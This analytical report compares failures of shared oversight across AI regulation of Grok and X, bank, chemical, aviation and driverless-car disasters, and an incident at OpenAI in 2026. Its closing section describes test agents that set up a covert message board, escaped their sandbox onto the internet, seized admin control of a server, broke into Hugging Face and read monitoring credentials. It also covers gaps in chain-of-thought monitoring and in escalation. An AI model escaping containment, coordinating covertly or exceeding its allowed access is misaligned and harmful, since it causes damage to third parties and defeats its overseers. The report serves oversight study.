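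An earlier check had failed. The DSA requires X to assess the risks of its services each year, and to send the Commission a separate assessment before adding a feature that could critically change those risks. X had been adding Grok to its platform since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report discussed child sexual abuse material and rated its spread a low risk.

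The Commission had some warning that Grok needed attention. IT-Online reported that it had asked X about the chatbot the previous September, partly because of antisemitic posts. Officials knew that Grok was part of the platform and could have checked whether the reports reflected this, though they may not have known about the image tool. Vergnolle wants the Commission to settle whether X had to assess Grok in those reports, among other questions.

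The standalone Grok app received much less scrutiny than the version inside X. Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act mainly covers search services, pornography and services where users can encounter one another's content. If a chatbot makes an illegal image for one person, without searching the internet or letting users share it with each other, the Act's duties on illegal content do not apply. Ofcom therefore could not investigate xAI for creating such images, but it was considering whether the app broke the rules on age checks for pornography.

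In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an inquiry into Grok's deployment on X, and the Irish inquiry also concerns images made within the platform. Of the four investigations, only the one by the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) named xAI. The ICO could investigate xAI under data protection law because a photo of a real person is personal data. An image of an entirely invented child might contain no personal data, which would leave the matter to the police.

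The regulators' powers overlapped less than one would expect from their number. When the Commission opened its case, national authorities lost their power to enforce the DSA over the same suspected breaches, according to the announcement reprinted in Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X*. Ireland's media regulator could take part but could no longer run its own case. This prevented conflicting decisions under the DSA, but it also kept national authorities from using that law to act faster if the Commission was slow. On 3 December, more than ten months after the Commission's investigation began, Vergnolle still wrote about it as undecided.

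A company may change its behaviour without a formal decision from a regulator. X said it had introduced measures against the images by early February, before any of the four regulators had ruled. In November, the Irish regulator asked X to stop training AI models on information that a separate agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, and X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). A request may work quickly when the company knows a fine could follow.

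EU law has since changed. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans companies from offering systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the provider has no adequate safeguards. The AI Office can now act against xAI over the standalone app as well as the version in X. But for AI built into large platforms, the European Parliament and Council made the platform's own DSA risk assessment the "first point of entry" for regulators, and X's assessment had left Grok out.

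Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban more than firmer enforcement of its existing rules. Her case is strong for the version inside X, because the DSA already required an assessment. The ban adds more for the standalone app, which that assessment might not have covered.

### The British design

Britain leaves AI to regulators that already oversee a field, such as Ofcom for online services, the ICO for personal data and the medicines regulator for medical devices. The government defended this approach in a 2023 white paper, arguing that the risks of AI depend on where people use it. A wrong answer from a chatbot matters more in a hospital than in a clothes shop, and a health regulator is better able to judge the harm. Existing regulators also already have staff and legal powers.

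Ofcom shows both the strength and the strain of this design. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, called it a "multiregulator" in evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). He said that online safety had added 450 people. That is about fifteen times the staff of the American testing office, CAISI, though Ofcom's people oversee a whole industry of websites and apps. They are also limited by a statute that Parliament wrote mainly for platforms and search engines. *X marks the spot*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, described Westminster as moving to close loopholes in that regime soon after the Grok case.

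Closing one loophole does not make any sector regulator responsible for a frontier model as a whole. If a chatbot explained to one user how to make a pathogen more infectious, the advice might involve no personal data, no medical device and no content shared with others. Ofcom and the ICO already coordinate with two other regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but this does not give them powers that none of the four has.

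The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and helping with biological weapons. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it can't demand a model, order a change or block a release. In this report's classification of failures, it is therefore a body that knows about a danger but cannot act on it. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and ministers, but ministers then have to persuade the company or find another law that applies.

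Keeping testing separate from enforcement has plausible benefits. A developer may show more to researchers who can't fine it or force its models off the market, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic. Researchers who never have to defend a ban in court can also report uncertain findings earlier. But when access is voluntary, a developer can refuse the test it most expects to fail, and the institute has no legal power to require it.

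The argument for the EU's single office is that a few companies supply the models behind products across 27 countries, so one office can examine each model once instead of every national authority having to find its own experts. Those authorities can also go to one place for information. This saves effort only if the office has enough specialists. The European Parliament and Council added a requirement to give it adequate resources, subject to the EU's ordinary budget process.

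The EU and UK systems divide expertise and legal power differently, but they cover many of the same models. The British institute might discover before a release that a model can help with a biological attack, while the AI Office has the legal power to have that model restricted in the EU. No law requires the institute to tell the AI Office, and the institute's agreement with the developer may limit what it can share.

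## Case reports from banking, chemicals, aircraft and driverless cars

In older industries, one body has often known of a danger while another had the power to act on it, and investigators have traced some of these cases almost hour by hour. This section describes four cases in which several bodies shared oversight. A bank failed, a fertiliser store exploded, two airliners crashed, and a driverless car dragged a pedestrian along a street.

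### Washington Mutual: an insurer that needed permission to look

Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008, when it had $307 billion in assets, was the largest bank failure in American history. Its primary supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), examined the bank every year, rated its soundness and could order it to change. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured its deposits and estimated that liquidating the bank would have cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty the insurance fund. The FDIC could send in its own examiners or take enforcement action, but only as a backup to OTS.

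The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) attributes the bank's failure mainly to risky lending with poor controls. Examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) criticised the bank's home lending year after year, but until 2008 OTS rated the bank 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. OTS also relied largely on the bank's own records to track whether managers had fixed hundreds of faults. It had set up its own tracking system in 2007 and used it for every thrift except Washington Mutual.

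Meanwhile, the FDIC's examiner for the bank was grading its risk on a separate scale.

| Period | FDIC's own grade (A best, E worst) | OTS rating (1 best, 5 worst) | Insurance premium the bank paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 to January 2004 | B | 2 | None |
| July 2004 to March 2007 | B/C | 2 | None |
| June to December 2007 | C | 2 | None |
| March 2008 | D | 3 | $9.1 million |
| June 2008 | E | 3 | $42.2 million |

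The FDIC's worries did not affect the premium because its regulations based it on the OTS rating and the bank's capital. For most of the period the bank paid nothing, first because of a legal limit on premiums and then because of a credit Congress had granted to older contributors. By June 2008 the FDIC had given the bank its worst grade but was still charging it the rate for the second-safest of four categories.

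The FDIC's access to the bank also depended on OTS. Under a 2002 agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that a bank was in trouble before it could send extra examiners, but it needed those examiners to find out. OTS refused the FDIC's request in September 2006 and relented about two months later. In 2007 OTS let FDIC staff in but kept them away from the home-loan files, which held the evidence of the weak lending standards that contributed to the bank's failure. OTS's grounds were that reading the files was the supervisor's job.

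Better access might not have been enough. The FDIC considered the bank increasingly risky but agreed with the OTS rating until 2008 because the loans were still performing and the bank was still profitable. Its staff told the inspectors general that nobody could have predicted how sharply house prices would fall. Both agencies judged the bank's condition mainly by losses that had already appeared, and no access agreement would fix that common-cause failure.

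In May 2008 the FDIC wanted a rating of 4 and another $5 billion in capital, while OTS wanted to keep the rating at 3. FDIC regional staff put their case in writing on 11 August. The FDIC took the matter to OTS headquarters on 8 September, where the chief operating officer replied that the regional offices should finish their own discussions first. OTS gave way on 18 September and closed the bank a week later.

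The FDIC could have tried to overrule OTS, but it first had to recommend action in writing and wait 60 days. It then needed approval from its board, which included the director of OTS. If it had started on 31 July, the wait would have ended four days after the bank closed. An emergency procedure avoided the wait but still required the board's approval. According to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, FDIC officials briefly considered enforcement and decided it would be easier to persuade OTS.

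Two of the six failures occurred here. OTS had the authority to force changes but did not use it in time. The FDIC learned of the danger but could not act on it quickly enough. The agencies' interests also differed, since a supervisor generally wants to help a bank recover, whereas an insurer wants to resolve its problems early, while a buyer would still pay something for the bank.

The inspectors general recommended wider access for the FDIC and premiums that relied less on the supervisor's ratings. The FDIC accepted both. In July 2010 it approved a new agreement with the other bank regulators that strengthened its right to examine banks. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* mentions a bill to eliminate OTS. Congress passed it that summer as the Dodd-Frank Act, and OTS closed in 2011.

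The effect of these reforms is hard to judge because large banks seldom fail. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, with the Federal Reserve as its supervisor and the FDIC as its insurer. Its collapse shows that this arrangement can still fail, but it doesn't show that the FDIC lacked access.

The lesson for AI is to check how long a backup power takes to use. If an agency must wait 60 days before it can restrict a dangerous model, the developer may have released another by then.

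### West, Texas: a chemical that fell between the rules

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser store in the town of West, Texas, heated about thirty tons of ammonium nitrate until it exploded, according to *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents. Twelve emergency responders and three members of the public died, according to the board's final report, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). More than 260 people were injured.

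At least four public bodies had some responsibility for the site or information about it.

| Body | Its role | Why it did not control the danger |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | Required accident plans for listed chemicals, including the ammonia at the site | Ammonium nitrate was not on its list |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Protected workers | Its rules did not deal adequately with this grade of fertiliser |
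| Department of Homeland Security | Guarded against theft of chemicals for use in bombs | The company had not reported its stock to the department |
| Texas health department | Collected yearly lists of stored chemicals | It knew of up to 270 tons but did not regulate how the company stored them |

AIHA's *CSB* (2016), an account in an industrial-hygiene magazine, quotes the investigators' description of the rules as a "patchwork". EPA and OSHA regulated dangerous chemicals in general, but neither had adequate rules for ammonium nitrate, which is the kind of gap where no body has the duty. The Department of Homeland Security had rules for ammonium nitrate but did not know about the site. The Texas health department could have told it, so the agencies also failed to combine their information.

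Occupational Health & Safety's *West Report Calls for OSHA, EPA Regulatory Changes* (2016) quotes the lead investigator, Johnnie Banks, as saying that emergency responders' training and reference materials had not adequately covered the risk that the fertiliser could detonate in a fire. Most of the dead were volunteer firefighters. Knowing that a building contains 270 tons of a chemical is little help to a fire crew that doesn't know when to stay away. An AI company's incident report could fail in the same way if it names the model involved but omits which computers the recipient should disconnect.

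In August 2013 President Obama signed Executive Order 13650, which required the agencies to coordinate their work on chemical sites, share data and review their rules. Homeland Security, EPA and the Labor Department, which includes OSHA, jointly led the effort. Comparing the agencies' lists could reveal sites that had reported to one agency and not to another, but it would still miss any site that had reported to none.

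The GAO, Congress's auditor, found in May 2014 that the total number of sites holding ammonium nitrate was still unknown, partly because agencies had different reporting rules. It identified at least 1,300 sites in 47 states. A 2021 GAO audit again found overlap and fragmentation among the federal chemical programmes and recommended more information sharing. Eight years of coordination had therefore not solved the problem, though the audits cannot show how much worse it would have been without the order.

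The order could not change the chemical rules by itself, since the agencies had to rewrite them through the usual process. The safety board asked EPA to add ammonium nitrate to its list, but EPA revised its accident rules in 2017 and 2024 without doing so. The board could not force EPA to act, because it can investigate accidents but has no enforcement authority (Texas Tribune, 2016). The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Explosion and Fire* (2016) page listed 19 recommendations, and about a year after the final report all 19 were still open.

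Of 40 Texas sites that stored the fertiliser in 2016, 83% were still within a quarter of a mile of a home. Better data can help officials find such sites, but someone also needs the authority to move them or make them safer.

### Boeing 737 MAX: a change that outran its paperwork

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) wrongly pushed the nose down in response to a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

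The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. American law lets the FAA delegate much of the certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who make decisions on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for all of Boeing's airliner programmes.

After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the FAA initially let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the project's certification plans. The FAA delegated more as the work went on, including approval of MCAS safety documents that it had first kept for itself.

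Boeing had designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns, but during flight tests it extended the software to low speeds, where MCAS could move the tail much more aggressively. The safety assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, Boeing added the low-speed settings in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the later versions. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment did not need updating.

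Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but Boeing described it piecemeal, in several documents and to groups that had little contact with each other. Nobody combined the information, and the reviewers thought the scattered descriptions made the system's implications hard to recognise. Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilots' training needs did not fully understand the system.

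The certification rules made the problem worse because, for a new version of an existing aircraft, they directed attention to the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737, so it fell outside the review, although it could now trigger powerful new software. The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which standards applied. An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving an approved model access to a new tool and testing only the tool.

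Boeing relied on pilots to correct any error and assumed they would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the tail surface by 0.27 degrees per second, so the surface would move only about one degree in that time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the problem.

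Boeing employees who acted for the FAA also had trouble reaching the agency. They had to try to resolve questions inside the company first, and after speaking to an FAA engineer they had to send Boeing's unit a summary of the conversation. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on these employees. Under this delegation, the people with the best information worked for the company whose work they were judging, as safety staff at an AI developer do.

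The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had recommended including Boeing's analysis of combined failures in the certification documents, but Boeing kept the analysis internal and did not give it to the FAA. Sharing it would not have guaranteed that the FAA found the fault, because it did not cover the low-speed version of MCAS, though an attentive reader might have noticed the omission.

After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, before the FAA did on 13 March. The foreign regulators' independence was valuable, but they acted too late to save the people on the second flight.

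The FAA appointed an independent team to evaluate the redesigned software, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also lets the FAA approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on the agency's behalf, and forbids manufacturers from interfering with their work.

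The Act also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight. That accident involved a manufacturing error, so it is poor evidence on whether the certification reforms work.

### Cruise: the agencies that saw the whole video

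On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Three regulators had power over Cruise. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued Cruise's permit to run cars without drivers, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated its passenger service. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, investigated safety defects. San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies dealt with the cars on the street but could not revoke a permit.

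The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told each regulator, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. Before the company met the regulators on 3 October, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Staff planned to show a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions the regulators asked. Notes from one preparatory meeting listed the car's second movement as the "biggest issue", but the staff who met the regulators did not bring it up.

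| Contact on 3 October | What Cruise showed or told officials | When Cruise supplied the full video |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 a.m., NHTSA | The video kept failing, and staff did not mention the dragging | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| 11:30 a.m., DMV | Staff probably tried to play the full video but had connection trouble, and did not mention the dragging | 13 October |
| About 12:30 p.m., CPUC | In a phone call, an employee did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
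| 3:30 p.m., city agencies | The full video played without trouble, and staff confirmed the second movement when asked | Shown at the meeting |

The city officials noticed the movement almost immediately. They had the video replayed up to six times and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it. Two of the Cruise employees on the call, one of whom later compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning", were also watching the video for the first time.

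The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency but did not name the agency. On 10 October it asked Cruise for a longer recording from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed the DMV a six-camera version that lacked the clearest angles, then uploaded the original video when officials objected. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of the danger and partly because Cruise had not disclosed the car's movement.

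Of the four cases, this one comes closest to showing a second overseer catching what the first had missed. The city agencies saw the danger but had no power over the permit. The DMV, which had that power, had missed the danger and learned of it through a channel that Cruise did not control. A separate information channel can therefore be valuable even when it starts from a body that cannot act.

The city agencies also saw the second movement partly by luck. All the agencies depended on Cruise for the video, and the city's viewing happened to work. Some Cruise officials had been reluctant to show the video to the transport agency because they considered it an adversary and expected a leak. If those officials had got their way, the city agencies might have missed the second movement too.

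NHTSA also had the full video within a day of the crash, and its staff noticed the dragging when they watched it. But Cruise's first written report, prepared by a paralegal, omitted the dragging. Before filing the second report eight days after the crash, he asked colleagues for any updates and for news of the pedestrian's condition. One answered only about the pedestrian, and the paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA that nothing had changed. Cruise mentioned that the car had pulled her forward only in the 30-day report, after GM had urged it to.

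Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. Some employees also recalled colleagues' relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm's report documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's.

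IoT World Today's *Cruise Under DOJ Investigation Following Published Report on Self-Driving Taxi Accident* describes the federal investigations under way when the law firm's report came out. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The law firm's chronology is still useful, but its conclusion about intent now looks too generous to Cruise.

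The suspension had much larger consequences than the fine. Cruise recalled 950 cars and stopped driverless operations everywhere. Its chief executive resigned and many employees lost their jobs (SFist, *Cruise Offers Mea Culpa in Form of Third Party Report*, 2024). GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

California has since given local police a formal role. From July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV. The notice creates a record that the company cannot easily deny, but the DMV still relies on the company to report it. If the police also sent a copy directly to the DMV, that would preserve the independent route that worked in 2023.

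### What investigators of disasters can and cannot learn

These investigations are good at reconstructing the order of events. The emails between OTS and the FDIC show when each agency objected and how the other replied, which no survey or statistical study could have revealed. The investigations also distinguish failures that look alike from outside. Both the FDIC in 2006 and the DMV on the morning of 3 October 2023 lacked information they needed, but another agency had refused the FDIC, while a company had given the DMV a faulty presentation.

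Case reports are much weaker evidence of how often shared oversight fails. Suppose a second overseer catches 80% of the dangers that the first one misses. Investigators mostly study the 20% that both miss, because those turn into disasters. Someone who read only their reports might conclude that the second overseer was useless, although it had prevented four out of five disasters.

Aviation shows why it matters that case reports leave out successes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that only one passenger had died on an American airliner in more than ten years. Most aviation authorities delegated some certification work throughout that time. The review criticised the FAA's supervision of Boeing but did not recommend ending delegation, and two crashes would have been a weak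 basis for doing so.

Investigators also know the outcome, so they can pick out the one revision of Boeing's software that mattered from thousands of pages. An engineer at the time lacked that knowledge. The value of an FDIC grade of E as a warning depends on how many banks with that grade survived, even if it looks clear in hindsight. The inspectors general acknowledged that it was speculative to say earlier enforcement would have saved Washington Mutual. The aviation reviewers went further, suggesting that closer FAA involvement would probably have made MCAS safer. Their reasoning is plausible, but nobody can rerun the certification to check.

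A fairer test would include warnings that proved false and dangers that somebody stopped in time. For AI, investigators could take a random sample of all alerts at several developers and trace who received each one and what they did. That would show how often handoffs fail during normal operations, and how often a second reviewer acts on a warning that the first dismissed.

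## How warnings were lost inside one company: OpenAI, May to July 2026

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 is the closest thing in AI to an air-crash investigation, except that the company was investigating itself. It covers the break-in at Hugging Face, which grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access but let them fetch software packages from an internal server. The agents also used that server in ways OpenAI hadn't intended, to leave each other notes, which grew into a message board, and to reach the internet.

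The timeline below combines OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Started the message board, then reached the internet | Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw both |
| 26 to 27 June | Took administrator control of the server | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
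| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8 to 10 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and contained it |
| 16 to 17 July | Kept working against OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
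| 19 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | The two companies found that they were investigating the same events |

### Late May: a team sees the message board

The first note on the board looked harmless: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Two weeks later, agents first used the server to get onto the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. The team had seen both behaviours that the break-in would depend on, 46 days before it happened.

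OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom it told, so the type of failure is uncertain. The team may have told the wrong person, who let the matter drop, or nobody may have had a duty to report what the team saw. OpenAI writes that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents, which gives some support to the second possibility.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in late May, lists employee reports as one way to detect an AI safety incident. A response plan then sets out how to judge the severity and which teams to notify. But employees have to recognise something as a possible incident before they report it, and an agent asking its neighbours for a missing file may have seemed merely odd.

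Whoever ran the training could presumably have paused it, and May may have been the best time to do so. The model that later drove the attack trained while the message board and the internet route were open, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded it for probing systems it was not supposed to touch. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a video of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of training for a new "highly persistent" model, apparently this one, to 11 June. If so, OpenAI had about two weeks to close both routes before then.

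### 27 June: on-call staff let the test continue

The next warning came from a security tool, which detected something systematically probing machines on the research network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

This notice reached people with the right expertise, who correctly identified the source but misjudged how serious the problem was. The advice is easier to understand given the purpose of the test, since agents that are supposed to hack will set off hacking alerts. But OpenAI had assigned the agents practice targets that did not include its own server.

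Two of the six failures of shared oversight may have contributed, although a misjudgement by the right person is not itself one of the six. If nobody had told the responders about the internet access that the other team saw in May, nobody had combined the pieces of information. The responders may also have lacked the power to act on what they knew. OpenAI writes that they "advised" but does not say whom they advised or who would have made the decision. Its later rules let responders end an experiment, which suggests that they may not clearly have had that option in June.

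The evening before the alert, the agents had created two administrator accounts for themselves on the server. Responders discovered the agents' administrator-level control only on 5 July, nine days after it began.

### 5 to 7 July: OpenAI repairs the server and restarts the tests

The volume of the agents' activity caused the server to fail late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover, and opened a security incident. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a replacement online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server's software. Testing resumed on 7 July.

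OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The people leading the response did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The rebuild wiped the board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect.

This is the clearest example of the failure to combine information. One team had seen the board in May, and responders had described it in June. Information was lost even among people working on incident response. The leaders in July did not know what the June responders had found eight days earlier.

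Information moved much faster when there was an established way to report it. Security teams customarily report a software flaw to its maker, and JFrog heard about this one within about a day. OpenAI seems to have had no similar custom for reporting that agents were secretly cooperating.

Unlike an outside evaluator that knows of a danger but cannot act, the leaders could take the server offline, and probably could have kept the tests off too, but they did not know why they should. They handled the incident as a break-in and closed the hole the intruder had used. An ordinary intruder might have gone elsewhere, but these agents were bound to return when OpenAI restarted the test, and the test gave them a reason to cheat. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the later board. Agents were back on the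 internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

### 16 to 20 July: two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into it. The company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions and thought the attacker had used a framework built for security research, but it did not know which model was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, though Willison's timeline dates this contact to 16 July.

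Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had discovered that agents in one of its security tests had taken over a server. Hugging Face found the name of that server during its investigation, although OpenAI does not say when. Nobody connected the two findings, the same failure as on 5 July, but this time between companies. OpenAI could have stopped the tests but did not know it needed to, and Hugging Face could only defend its own machines.

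The connection was harder to make at the time than it looks in hindsight. Hugging Face suggested that the attacker might be using a commercial model with its guardrails broken or a freely available one, and did not mention the possibility of a developer's own test. The OpenAI staff who made contact asked what any worried customer would ask. That may also explain why this account differs from a Reuters report carried in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, whose sources said the companies did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but would not identify them.

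The agents were still running. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. If the customer enquiry on 17 July had revealed the connection, OpenAI could have stopped the tests before this happened.

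On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. The companies then compared their evidence and realised they were investigating the same attack.

OpenAI gave its monitoring too much credit when it first announced its involvement on 21 July. After describing the attack on Hugging Face, it wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the technical report, the alert concerned later activity against OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI found the link only after it contacted Hugging Face about something else.

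Stopping the model everywhere took even longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving its family of models, but six days later they found another version still in use.

### What OpenAI has left open

The technical report shows that people received warnings in May, June and early July, but it leaves out who heard about the May observation, who received the advice on 27 June and who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI also does not say whether its Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee knew about any of these events before 19 July. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents and the "process and operating practices" that shaped its response to this one.

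OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it writes that they "should have". In the post, it also acknowledges that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident.

No outsider has checked this part of the story. METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. Better evidence may come from state officials. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and others have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

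Former employees could also fill in some of the gaps. In October, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had fired safety staff involved in investigating the hack. Three of them published a letter disputing allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The dispute is another reason to want an account that OpenAI did not write, though it is not evidence that the technical report is wrong.

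### Was poor detection the main fault?

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's tools were not good enough to show its staff what the agents were doing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reads the technical report as clear evidence of inadequate monitoring. On this view, reassigning responsibility would have achieved little.

OpenAI has expanded its use of automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI says that if the current system had been running at the time, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

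The explanation is strong for 8 to 19 July. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the first few days, and OpenAI reports no alert until the 19th. Four people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which makes it hard for employees to watch them all in real time.

The explanation is much weaker for the weeks before the break-in. People at OpenAI had noticed something wrong 46 days, 14 days and 6 days before it. The new monitor would have added a fourth warning about a day before. On 27 June, staff received a very similar alert, confirmed that it was real, and let the test continue.

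OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts might have changed that decision, because the June responders could not have shown that the alert was false. But the rule governs who must act, and it would have worked with OpenAI's existing monitoring if someone had classed the alert as severe.

The claim about the new monitor also deserves some caution. OpenAI tested its monitors on the incident after it happened, and during the investigation it improved their ability to recognise the behaviour involved. It also gives no false alarm rate, and staff would soon ignore a monitor that paged them whenever an agent in a hacking test tried to hack something.

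Most of the necessary technology also existed before July. OpenAI was already using such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that reading agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". Detection was therefore poor partly because of decisions about what to monitor.

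Months before the attack, at least two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report of the warning, based on emails the newspaper had seen. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman responded that the company takes every safety report seriously, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

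If the employees' account is right, their warning reached people with the power to act, who chose speed instead. None of the six failures describes this, and clearer reporting lines would not have prevented it. But the emails seem to have been about monitoring in general, so they do not explain why specific sightings of the message board led to no action.

On balance, poor escalation and judgement explain the events up to 7 July better than poor detection does, while missing monitors best explain the twelve days after that. Acting on the earlier warnings might not have prevented the attack. When OpenAI closed one route to the internet, the agents found another within days, so a quick repair in June might only have brought the July events forward. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the tests paused until it had isolated them properly.

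### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI is adding a protocol to its AI safety response plan for cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Much of this was not yet in place in August. The protocol will set levels of severity and say which behaviours staff must escalate at each level, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. If such a list had existed in May, the team that saw the message board would have had a definite reason to report it, even if the notes looked harmless.

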